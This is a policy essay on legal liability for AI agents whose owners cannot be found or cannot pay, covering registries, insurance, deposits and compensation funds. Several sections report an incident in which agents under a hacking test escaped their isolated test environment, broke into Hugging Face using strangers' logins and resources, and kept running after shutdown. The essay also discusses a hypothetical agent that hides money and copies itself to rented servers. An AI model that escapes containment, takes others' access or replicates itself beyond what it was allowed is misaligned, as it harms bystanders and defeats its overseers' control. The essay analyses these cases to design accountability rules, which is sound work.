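Desai and Riedl (2026) doubt that the law should treat software like a human agent. They argue that ordinary software design already deals with several of the supposed problems, and may control software more strongly than the law controls a human agent. In the client-server arrangement they describe, an agent has to send a request to another company's computer, which can reject it. For example, a payment server can reject a purchase above Ana's limit without anyone having to sue. This is persuasive where the server has the limit on record, but it doesn't help the guesthouse that willingly sends its money to a scammer.

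Existing law can also hold developers, deployers and users responsible. Srinivasan (2026) argues that these rules assume a single agent with a clear chain of command, while real systems increasingly combine agents from several providers. Srinivasan proposes requiring systems that make actions traceable. A registry could provide this traceability without creating a new kind of company.

Legal persons that are not human also have a long history. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. It concludes that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* discusses a related objection, that an AI has no money to lose and no body to imprison. An A-corp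 would give the agents money to lose, but a court would still need a human to question about what had happened.

A new company would add very little for Ana's booking, because the travel company is already a legal person with assets and can register as the owner of record and accept responsibility for everything its agents sign. An agent-run company would be more useful for a business that agents operate for months with little human involvement, since it would keep the business's money and debts separate from the owner's. The registry should accept such a company as an owner of record only if the entry also names a human who controls the company and can shut down its agents.

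## When no owner can be found

Even if a registry requires a named human on every entry, some owners will be impossible to find. The named person may have died or given a false name, and some agents will never have been registered. The authorities' next step should depend on why the owner is missing.

### Why an owner may be missing

Sometimes investigators know everyone involved, but each party blames another. Suppose a faulty agent at the travel company cancels 200 guests' bookings. The company blames the model, the developer blames the company's instructions, and the specialist firm that dealt with the hotels blames both. Their contracts and logs could settle the dispute by showing who wrote the instructions, which version of the model ran, and who could have stopped it.

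Such disputes already occur. US law is unclear on whether the company that built the model or the business that used it is to blame for a rogue agent, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts a case in which a customer sued Air Canada over a discount that its chatbot had promised. The airline blamed the chatbot, arguing that it was a "separate legal entity", and lost.

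A deployer may also hide, typically by giving the host a false name, paying from an untraceable wallet, and connecting through services that conceal network addresses. But somebody is still instructing the agent or paying for its server, so those payments and connections are the best leads. In at least one recorded case, in February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code for a plotting library. The operator later contacted Shambaugh but stayed anonymous.

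An agent could outlast its owner if its server bills come out of an account that still has money in it. A death certificate or the company register would show that the owner was gone, while missed renewals and unanswered letters would suggest that a living owner had abandoned the agent. The agent would probably still legally belong to somebody. A dead person's property goes to their estate, and the property of a dissolved British company goes to the Crown, which can disclaim it. The difficulty is finding someone who has the password and is willing to use it. There seems to be no documented case of an agent doing serious harm after its owner was gone or had abandoned it.

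The hardest case is a copy running on resources its owner does not control. Its code, memory or keys would match the original's, but the server account would be in another name and the original owner would not be billed for it. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent called Lucy that moves money into a wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, says that nobody has yet documented such a system, although existing technology would allow one. The nearest real event is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents used strangers' accounts and computing resources, although the models themselves were running in OpenAI's own test environment.

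### How investigators traced the Hugging Face agents

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company still did not know which model the agents used or who was running them. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

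OpenAI made the connection. Its technical report on the incident gives these dates (OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities at the time):

- 8 July: agents got out of the isolated test environment and reached the internet.
- 11 to 13 July: they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 17 July: OpenAI, having read the announcement, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.
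- 19 July: a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. Nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an account that the agents had used at a third company. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the third company.
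- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The identification came nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. It rested on the matching credentials, the server name and the shared account. Any one of these might have had an innocent explanation, but a coincidence of all three was very unlikely. Luck also helped, because the alert that started OpenAI's search was about activity that had not contributed to the break-in.

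Establishing the scale of the attack took longer. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found in late August that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, not one or two as people had thought.

California could easily identify a defendant because OpenAI had both made the models and run the agents. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, which makes it a "public nuisance" under state law, and that its safety promises were deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits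 from the practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case is at an early stage, and OpenAI may still win.

### What an anonymous operator would have hidden

Suppose somebody had run the same agents under a false name on rented servers, and had said nothing afterwards.

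| Fact | Where it came from | With an anonymous operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | No second company to compare evidence with |
| A recognisable server name | Hugging Face's investigation | Probably a generic name that leads to a host |
| Which models took part | OpenAI's records | A guess from the agents' behaviour |
| Why they did it | OpenAI's records of the test they were trying to solve | It would look like ordinary theft |
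| How many there were | METR's review, with OpenAI's cooperation | An estimate from the victim's logs |
| Whether they had stopped | OpenAI shut them down | Unknown |

Motive affects how people respond to an incident. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Without OpenAI's account of what happened, police would reasonably have looked for a criminal.

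Hugging Face would still have had its own logs, which police could have taken to the hosts. But those logs would have led first to bystanders, including a user of the third company whose login had leaked and a customer of the cloud company Modal whose application the agents had taken over. Registering the agents would not have solved this by itself, since an agent using somebody else's login has no reason to present its own identifier. A registry number on the operator's hosting account would have been more useful.

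### Whom US law and two new bills would make liable

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, says that companies answer for their agents under existing consumer protection law. He compares an agent to a tool, and says that "audit trails tell the real story" about who told it to do what. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Intent is hard to prove if an agent broke in while its operator expected it to take a test. Stanciuc quotes a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

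Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the hacking law to make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a separate test for each. An operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

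When an agent has no known operator, the part of the bill that covers developers matters most, because it doesn't require anyone to find the person who started the agent. Somebody would still have to work out which model the agent used. The bill is also limited to hacking, so it would not help the guesthouse that sent €400 to a scammer.

The SAFE AI Act focuses on developers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would deal directly with the problem of intent. The government could also stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*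 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But the legislation is about frontier AI, the most advanced models, and a small open model is enough to run a scam.

Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. None of these proposals is law.

### Choosing who answers by default

When several known parties blame one another, the deployer is the best party to hold responsible by default. Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, because otherwise a business could escape responsibility by replacing its staff with software. The hotel would then make one claim against the travel company, which could recover the money from the developer or the specialist firm if either was at fault. The travel company chose both firms and has the contracts, while the hotel may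 not know that either firm exists.

If nobody can find the deployer of a registered agent, the authorities can turn to the last owner of record, as British councils can with abandoned cars. Under the Refuse Disposal (Amenity) Act 1978, a council that removes an abandoned car can recover its costs from the person who owned it when it was left there, unless that person shows that they had no part in leaving it and did not know about it. The owner of an agent could likewise stay answerable until the registry recorded a sale or a retirement. An owner who had taken reasonable precautions, lost control of a copy anyway, and reported it promptly would have a defence. Continuing liability would encourage owners to close old entries, but it might also discourage them from registering at all, so owners who never register should be treated no better than those who do.

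It seems fairer to make developers pay when their own carelessness contributed to the harm than to make them always pay. A missing owner does not prove that the developer was careless, and a developer has no control over altered copies of a model it has published. Always charging the developer is attractive because developers are few and some are rich, but it requires identifying the model, which Hugging Face could not do even with 17,000 recorded events to study.

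Hosts can stop an agent, but making them pay for the damage it causes would work badly. Suppose a small host has 10,000 customers who each pay €5 a month. One agent that caused €400,000 in damage would cost the host eight months' revenue. A host facing that risk would probably demand large deposits or turn small customers away. A better rule would make the host liable only if it ignored a credible warning. EU law already takes roughly this approach to illegal content. A host isn't liable for material it didn't know about, provided it acts promptly once it finds out.

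| Why the owner is missing | Who should answer first | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parties blame one another | The deployer | Any other party that was at fault |
| The deployer is hiding | The deployer, once found; the host must act on a warning | The agent's own assets |
| The owner has died, dissolved or abandoned the agent | The estate, or the last owner of record | The agent's own assets |
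| A copy is outside its owner's control | The last owner of record, with the defence above | A careless developer, then the agent's own assets |

### Claims against the agent's own assets

Maritime law has long allowed people to sue a ship, which is useful when the owner is abroad and the ship is in port. A court officer seizes the vessel, and the owner can get it back by providing security for the claim. If no owner appears, the court can sell the ship and divide the money among the claimants, and the buyer takes it free of their claims. Owners can lose a ship even if they did nothing wrong. In 1844 the US Supreme Court let the government keep the *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had attacked other vessels without the owners' knowledge, although the owners got the cargo back.

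Courts have used a related approach with cryptocurrency. In the 2019 English case *AA v Persons Unknown*, an insurer had paid a ransom in bitcoin and traced most of it to an account at the exchange Bitfinex. The High Court ordered that the bitcoin stay where it was, even though nobody could name the hackers. A court could similarly have the money in Lucy's wallet frozen if an exchange held it or if it was in a stablecoin that the issuer could freeze.

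An agent is a much poorer target than a ship, though. A ship has to come into port, where officials can seize it, and is often worth more than the claim. An agent's wallet might contain $30. Seizing its program would raise little money because anyone with a copy can make another almost for free.

The thing also has to count as property. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that pools users' cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers, among others, had used it, relying on a law that allowed the government to block property in which a foreign person had an interest. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them. Their creators had permanently given up the power to alter or remove them, and nobody could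 stop others from using them.

Most agents are different because they need a computer, and whoever owns the computer can switch it off. Current models are far too large to run on a blockchain. The ruling would be more relevant if an agent kept its money in an unchangeable contract that automatically paid the agent's bills. A stablecoin issuer could block the contract's address, as Circle did with Tornado Cash addresses in 2022, but that would trap the money of everyone else who used the contract. The ruling interpreted one sanctions law and binds federal courts in only three states, so a court elsewhere might decide differently.

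### The order of response

Registries, hosts and payment companies would need to agree on a procedure before the first case arrives. A sensible order would be:

1. Preserve the logs. The registry asks every company it can identify, including the victim, to stop deleting records about the agent. OpenAI found the matching credentials only because its staff had saved the files from the account at the third company. A House bill would require companies to preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.
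2. Notify the hosts. Each host finds the account behind the network address and pauses the machine without erasing it. The machine's memory may contain the agent's keys and its owner's instructions. The model provider should get the same notice, because cutting off the model can stop an agent whose server is out of reach.
3. Suspend the credentials. The registry suspends the agent's identifier and the token at the top of its delegation chain, so that services refuse its subagents too. For an unregistered agent, the registry can circulate the key or wallet address it has been using.
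4. Hold the assets. Banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers freeze the money, and the host holds any unused computing credit. If a court extends the freeze, it also appoints somebody to look after the assets.
5. Hear claimants. The registry publishes a notice and contacts every address it has. In 2022 an English court let a claimant deliver legal papers by sending digital tokens to the wallets involved, and a registry could do that too. Anyone claiming to own the agent should have to show more than its key, which may be stolen. Payment records for the server would be better evidence.

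Suppose the court is holding €6,000, the procedure has cost €1,000, and valid claims total €20,000. Each victim would get 25% of their loss, so the guesthouse would recover €100 of its €400. If any money were left after every victim had been paid in full, the owner should have time to claim it. In Britain, the owner of an abandoned car has a year to claim the proceeds of its sale, less the council's costs.

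This order suits an agent that is no longer causing harm. If the harm continues, the host should pause the machine first and save its memory at the same time.

#### Stopping the wrong agent

If a registry had suspended every account in the Hugging Face logs, it would have punished people whose logins the agents had taken. Shared network addresses and stolen keys can also point to the wrong agent, and a dishonest business could complain about a competitor's agent to get it shut down.

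One way to decide is to compare the expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that this is the harmful agent, *H* the harm a pause would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the pause if it is not. Pausing makes sense when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*)

Suppose the harmful agent is taking €2,000 an hour. If pausing an innocent shop's agent would cost €500 an hour, the registry should act once it is more than 20% sure. If the suspected agent schedules operations at a hospital, and pausing it would cost €50,000 an hour, the registry should be about 96% sure before acting. Nobody will have exact figures in an emergency, but rough estimates show why the same evidence can justify pausing one agent and not another.

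Waiting can also do harm. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders linked unusual activity on its network to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

A registry can limit the harm from mistakes by pausing as little as possible. It could pause one instance first, and then the parent's token only if the harm continued. A human should review each pause within an hour or so, and anyone who knowingly made a false complaint should have to pay for the interruption. But a narrow pause may miss other copies. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved by 23 July, and then found one more version running on 29 July. An outside authority without the owner's records would probably miss more.

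### A credit record for agents without owners

Lopez argues that the Hugging Face hack shows the need for a credit system for AI. Lopez sees problems with destroying agents like Lucy on sight, and also with waiting to learn whether they are conscious, since philosophers have argued for centuries about how to know whether another mind has experiences.

A credit record could work without settling that question. Suppose Lucy pays its server bills on time for six months and the host signs a statement confirming this. Other services could then let Lucy make larger purchases, and could refuse to deal with it if it harmed somebody. An agent that needed computing power to pursue its goals would have something to lose, even if it had no owner to sue.

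Reputation records tied to an agent's key would work best for agents that already behave well. An agent with a bad record could create a new key and start again. Services could keep limits low for newcomers, but a patient agent could do 100 small jobs honestly and then disappear with the payment for a large one. Several agents under the same control could also vouch for one another.

Copying makes the record less meaningful. If Lucy has a good record and makes 17 copies, each copy could present the same history, although none of them earned it separately. If Lucy and her copies all share one record, one faulty copy could cause the others to lose access.

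Giving an agent a bad record also doesn't compensate the victim. If agents could get servers and payments on their own credit, an owner might release a risky agent and deny any connection with it. Services could guard against this by requiring a deposit and a guarantor for the agent's debts, either a human or a company. The guarantor could then be the agent's owner of record.

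## When the owner cannot pay

Suppose the police trace the scam to Daniel and the guesthouse wins its case against him, but he has already spent the €400 and owns almost nothing. Economists call someone like him judgment-proof, meaning that he has too little money or insurance to pay the damages a court could award. The guesthouse loses its money, and an owner who knows they could never pay has less reason to prevent the harm.

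In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

### What care is worth to an owner with $50,000

Imagine a two-person firm with $50,000 in assets whose agent orders medicines for a group of hospitals. Each year, the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake that causes $10 million in harm. The firm could cut that chance to 0.2% by spending $20,000 a year on testing the agent and reviewing its large orders.

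| | Without care | With care | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| The firm's expected liability | $500 | $100 | $400 |

Spending $20,000 to save $80,000 is clearly worthwhile for society. But the firm itself saves only $400, so if it thinks only about money it will skip the testing. Care pays for the firm only when

(1% − 0.2%) × assets > $20,000

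which means assets of more than $2.5 million.

The firm may also run an agent that nobody should run. If this one earns $30,000 a year, it is not worth running even with care, since the testing and the remaining risk together cost $40,000. The firm will still run it because it expects to lose only $500.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm owes damages however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm owes nothing, so care removes all $500 of expected liability. Shavell finds that a negligence rule makes the problem smaller. In this example, the assets needed fall from $2.5 million to $2 million, but the firm with $50,000 still has no financial reason to test.

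The example also assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, that the harm is always the same size, and that a court can take everything the firm owns. In practice, owners can move assets out of reach, which makes the problem worse. The model also treats care as effort rather than spending. If the firm pays for its testing in cash, it has only $30,000 left to lose, and care then saves it $440. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, mentions this complication and sets it aside.

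Finally, the example assumes that victims always find the owner. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists have often treated owners who cannot pay and owners nobody can find as the same problem. The two problems need different remedies. If victims trace only one agent in ten, even an owner with $10 million saves just $8,000 by taking care. A registry could fix the tracing problem, but it would do nothing about the firm with $50,000.

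### Making the owner buy insurance

Now suppose the law requires the firm to buy liability insurance. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out and can see whether the firm tests its agent, the price of care changes completely:

| Cover | Premium without care | Premium with care | Saving | Does $20,000 of care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | No |
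| $2.5 million | $25,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | Breaks even |
| $3 million | $30,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 | Yes |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | Yes |

The firm therefore has reason to be careful only if its cover exceeds $2.5 million, or slightly less if its own money is also at risk. A law requiring $1 million of cover would give victims some compensation but leave the agent as dangerous as before. Full cover would also end the business that earns $30,000 a year, because the premium and testing would cost $40,000.

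The firm would not buy full insurance voluntarily. Without insurance, it would bear only $50,000 of a possible $10 million loss, so 99.5% of its premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

All this depends on the insurer being able to see how much care a firm takes. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium. A firm with full cover then gains nothing from testing, and Shavell shows that it may take even less care than it would without insurance. The insurer will expect this and charge $100,000, which the firm can't afford.

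Insurance that covers only part of the loss can also weaken an owner's incentive to take care, because paying the premium leaves the owner with less to lose. Shavell gives an example, restated here in thousands of dollars. An owner with $50,000 could cause $100,000 in harm, and spending $2,490 on care would cut the probability from 15% to 10%. Care reduces the owner's expected loss by $2,500, so it is just worthwhile. If the owner has to pay a $4,000 premium that doesn't depend on care, only $46,000 is left to lose. Care then reduces the expected loss by only $2,300, which is less than it costs, so the owner stops taking it.

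### Whether insurers can observe care

An insurer can easily verify some precautions, such as whether a payment service enforces an agent's spending limit or whether the owner's key is in a security chip. It is harder to tell whether somebody reads the test results or reviews orders properly.

Insurers currently know little about this. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, respondents relied mostly on opinion because insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI". The think tank CSIS quotes the survey in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It also cites a discouraging study of cyber insurance by law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently.

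Two start-ups are trying to do better. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures agents and has its own safety standard for them. Harbor, a San Francisco company, wants to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad decisions, and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Continuous monitoring would come much closer to the model's assumptions, but it would also give the insurer a detailed record of the customer's business.

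An insurer that can observe how careful its policyholders are may encourage more care than ordinary liability would. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street has a reason to pay for it. An insurer covering many agents could similarly pay to find a fault they share.

### Five ways to have money available

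| Measure | Who pays | What incentive remains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The owner pays premiums; the insurer pays victims | A careful owner pays less, if the insurer can observe care | The insurer can't tell who is careful, or the policy lapses |
| Deposit or bond | The owner, in advance or through a guarantor | The owner can lose the deposit | It is too small, or earlier victims have used it up |
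| Minimum capital | The company that owns the agent | The company can lose its capital | The money is gone before the claim arrives |
| Liability shared with developer or host | The developer or host, if the owner can't | They insist on care, if they can observe it | They have no control over the agent, or they limit their own assets |
| Industry fund | Every contributor, through a levy | Very little, unless the levy reflects risk | Careful owners pay for careless ones; one disaster empties it |

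A deposit is available whatever the owner did. Insurers normally refuse to cover a customer's own fraud, so a policy in Daniel's name probably wouldn't repay the guesthouse. A €5,000 deposit would, and could repay 11 more victims of the same scam. For the hospital firm, however, the deposit would have to exceed $2.5 million to make testing worthwhile. A surety bond ties up less money, because a guarantor promises to pay the victims and then recovers the money from the owner. The guarantor therefore has a reason to investigate the owner first.

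A minimum capital requirement keeps the money inside the business, where the owner can keep using it but can also lose it. It also excludes some operators who should be allowed in. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an operator who could easily pay $100,000. Insurance would let that operator in, which is why the 2005 paper finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care. When they can't, either requirement may be better.

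Sharing liability works best when the other party has money and can control what the agent does, which is usually true of deployers but not of hosts. Developers have more money than most owners, but their contracts often pass the loss back to the customer. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A deployer that had paid $30,000 in that period and caused $10 million in harm could recover at most $30,000 from OpenAI for a fault in the model. The cap does not stop an injured third party from suing the developer directly, but Shavell cites research suggesting that companies facing this kind of shared liability may reduce their capital to limit what they can lose.

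A court can imprison an owner who cannot pay, so criminal law is still useful against someone like Daniel, though much less so against a firm that was merely careless.

An ownership registry could reasonably ask for a small deposit from every owner whose agent makes payments, and require insurance only for agents that could cause much larger losses. Small frauds are too common and involve too little money to justify an insurance investigation each time. For agents like the hospital firm's, the required cover should depend on how much is needed to give owners a financial reason to be careful, as well as on what victims are likely to lose.

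### What happens when a driver has no insurance

The same problem arises with cars, since a driver with $2,000 in the bank can cause a million dollars in injuries. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and 48 other states and the District of Columbia followed. New Hampshire instead requires drivers to show that they could pay. If an insured driver causes an accident, the insurer pays the victim up to the policy's limit. The insurer can then raise the driver's premium, which gives the driver a reason to be careful.

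Many drivers still don't have enough cover. Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025) puts the combined rate at 33.4% in 2023, ten percentage points higher than in 2017. Insurance Research Council's *Uninsured and Underinsured Motorists* gives the details:

| | 2017 | 2023 | Lowest, 2023 | Highest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | 12.6% | 15.4% | Maine, 5.7% | Mississippi, 28.2% |
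| Underinsured | 10.6% | 18.0% | District of Columbia, 4.6% | Colorado, 49.7% |

"Underinsured" here means that the victim's injuries cost more than the driver's policy would pay. That rate can rise when injuries become more expensive, even if nobody buys less insurance. A fixed minimum for agents would similarly go out of date as agents became able to spend more money.

Victims of uninsured drivers have two main ways to get paid. Their own insurance may include uninsured-motorist cover, which several states require, and in some places they can claim from a fund. When Shavell was writing, car insurers in New Jersey paid into a fund that covered the part of a judgment a driver couldn't pay. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Its members, the motor insurers, pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers.

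A fund for agents could work the same way. Suppose there are a million owners, 15.4% of them have no insurance, and each owner's agents cause an average of $50 in losses a year. The uninsured owners' agents would cause $7.7 million in losses a year, which a levy of about $9.10 on each insured owner would cover. If the uninsured owners' agents caused five times the average losses, the levy would rise to about $45.50. It would rise further if honest owners dropped their insurance to avoid paying it.

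The fund should try to recover what it pays from the responsible owner. Otherwise, owners will have a reason to let everyone else pay for the harm. The fund should also keep its procedure simple. Shavell cites a survey in which American victims received only 42% of what defendants paid in injury cases, with lawyers taking much of the rest. A guesthouse that has lost €400 should be able to claim by filling in a form and get a decision within weeks.

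A payment service could check an agent's cover before every large payment, whereas police can check only some of the cars that pass them. An agent that never presents an identifier would escape this check, and its victims would probably need the fund.

### What insurers offered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses caused by agents even though the insurer didn't charge for that risk. The industry calls this "silent" cover. AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes insurers' exposure to agents as largely unpriced. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, cites the AIUC report's estimate that more than 90% of that exposure may be in conventional policies. AIUC sells agent insurance, so it benefits if businesses worry about their existing cover. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI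 helped write the report.

Insurers have begun to remove this cover. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that the exclusion defines generative AI broadly enough to include any trained model that can create text, images or code, so most agents would probably fall within it. A general liability policy might not have covered the guesthouse's loss anyway, because such policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, not money sent to a scammer.

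The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for use in policies that cover directors' liability, professional errors and similar risks. It would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover if someone merely alleged that an agent was involved.

It is less clear how many customers these exclusions affect. CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, and counts more than 60 insurers that filed such requests in 2026. But a filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own. In July, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them (Carrier Management, 2026). By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described the exclusions as spreading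 through general and professional liability policies. ISO is also drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

Cyber insurers have mostly kept their cover and clarified its wording, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies are usually written for break-ins. If a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws and the agent exposes customer data, there may have been no hacker and no unauthorised access. Some in the industry are discussing excluding losses caused by agents that are working as designed.

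A smaller group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million, and premiums from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer, and Armilla up to $25 million. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. Munich Re's policy pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, which helps the company that relies on the model but doesn't directly compensate a stranger the model harms.

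*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, existing types of policy and exclusions. It found that some insurers emphasise declining accuracy and others false output or copyright. The comparison uses insurers' public statements, so it doesn't show which claims they would pay. Many owners would therefore have struggled to obey a law that required every agent to have insurance in 2026.

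### One fault in a thousand copies

Insurance works because accidents usually happen independently. A crash in Leeds doesn't make a crash in Lisbon more likely. But copies of an agent share the same faults, so they can fail together. Lyons gives the example of a factory's AI inspection system that passes an entire defective batch before anyone notices, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

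Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent. A faulty update makes each copy cause $20,000 in losses to a different victim, or $20 million altogether. If the company's policy has a total limit of $1 million, the insurer pays 5% of the losses. Each victim gets $1,000 if they share the money equally. If the insurer pays claims in the order they arrive, the first 50 victims are paid in full and the other 950 get nothing.

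If the $1 million limit applies to each agent instead, every claim is well within it and the insurer pays the full $20 million. But the insurer has also agreed to pay up to $1 billion if the copies do more damage, and few insurers would accept that risk.

Many policies also have a limit for each incident, so somebody has to decide whether a faulty update that affects 1,000 copies is one incident or 1,000. Suppose the update causes $20 million in losses, and the policy pays up to $1 million per incident, with no total limit, after the owner has paid the first $5,000. If the update counts as one incident, the owner pays $5,000 and the insurer $1 million, leaving almost $19 million unpaid. If it counts as 1,000 incidents, the insurer pays $15 million and the owner owes $5 million, which a small owner won't have. The policy should specify how it counts copies, and the insurer should pay victims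 in full and then collect the owner's share.

The shared fault also changes the risk when the average loss stays the same. Compare two groups of 1,000 copies:

- In the first, each copy has its own 0.1% chance a year of causing a $20,000 loss. The expected total is $20,000, and a total above $1 million is practically impossible.
- In the second, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 copies fail together. The expected total is again $20,000, but it consists of a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20 million.

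With a $1 million total limit, the insurer expects to pay only $1,000 a year for the second group. Preventing the shared fault would save society $20,000 a year but reduce the fair premium by only $1,000. A total limit can therefore bring back the judgment-proof problem even for an insured owner.

The number of copies may also change during the policy term. Say an insurer charges $200 for the year to cover ten agents at $20 each. After six months, the owner increases the number to 1,000. The average over the year is 505, so the right premium would have been $10,100. The insurer could charge by the number of copies running each month, or cap the number and require the owner to ask before exceeding it. Either way, the insurer would need the deployer's logs to count the copies.

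A hotel that sees proof of $1 million in insurance cover has a similar problem, because 999 other copies may be relying on the same money. For large contracts, the insurer could reserve part of the policy limit, much as the shared spending counter reserves part of a budget.

### When many owners fail at once

A fault in one model can affect unrelated owners whose agents use it. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, said insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that leads to "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues consider this the only truly new problem for insurers among those they studied. Insurers have discussed excluding it from cyber policies, and the broker Gallagher Re recommends that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, limit their combined exposure, according to The Royal Gazette.

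Developers' own insurance could not cover such losses either. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, enough to pay for at most 30 accidents of $10 million each.

One alternative is a mutual, in which members insure one another and so have a reason to watch how careful the others are. Afroze would base insurance for agents on shipowners' mutual clubs, which date from 1855. A mutual would spread ordinary losses well, but if every member's agents used the same faulty model, all the members would need money at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests a mutual for developers of the most advanced models. It adds catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, and government backstops.

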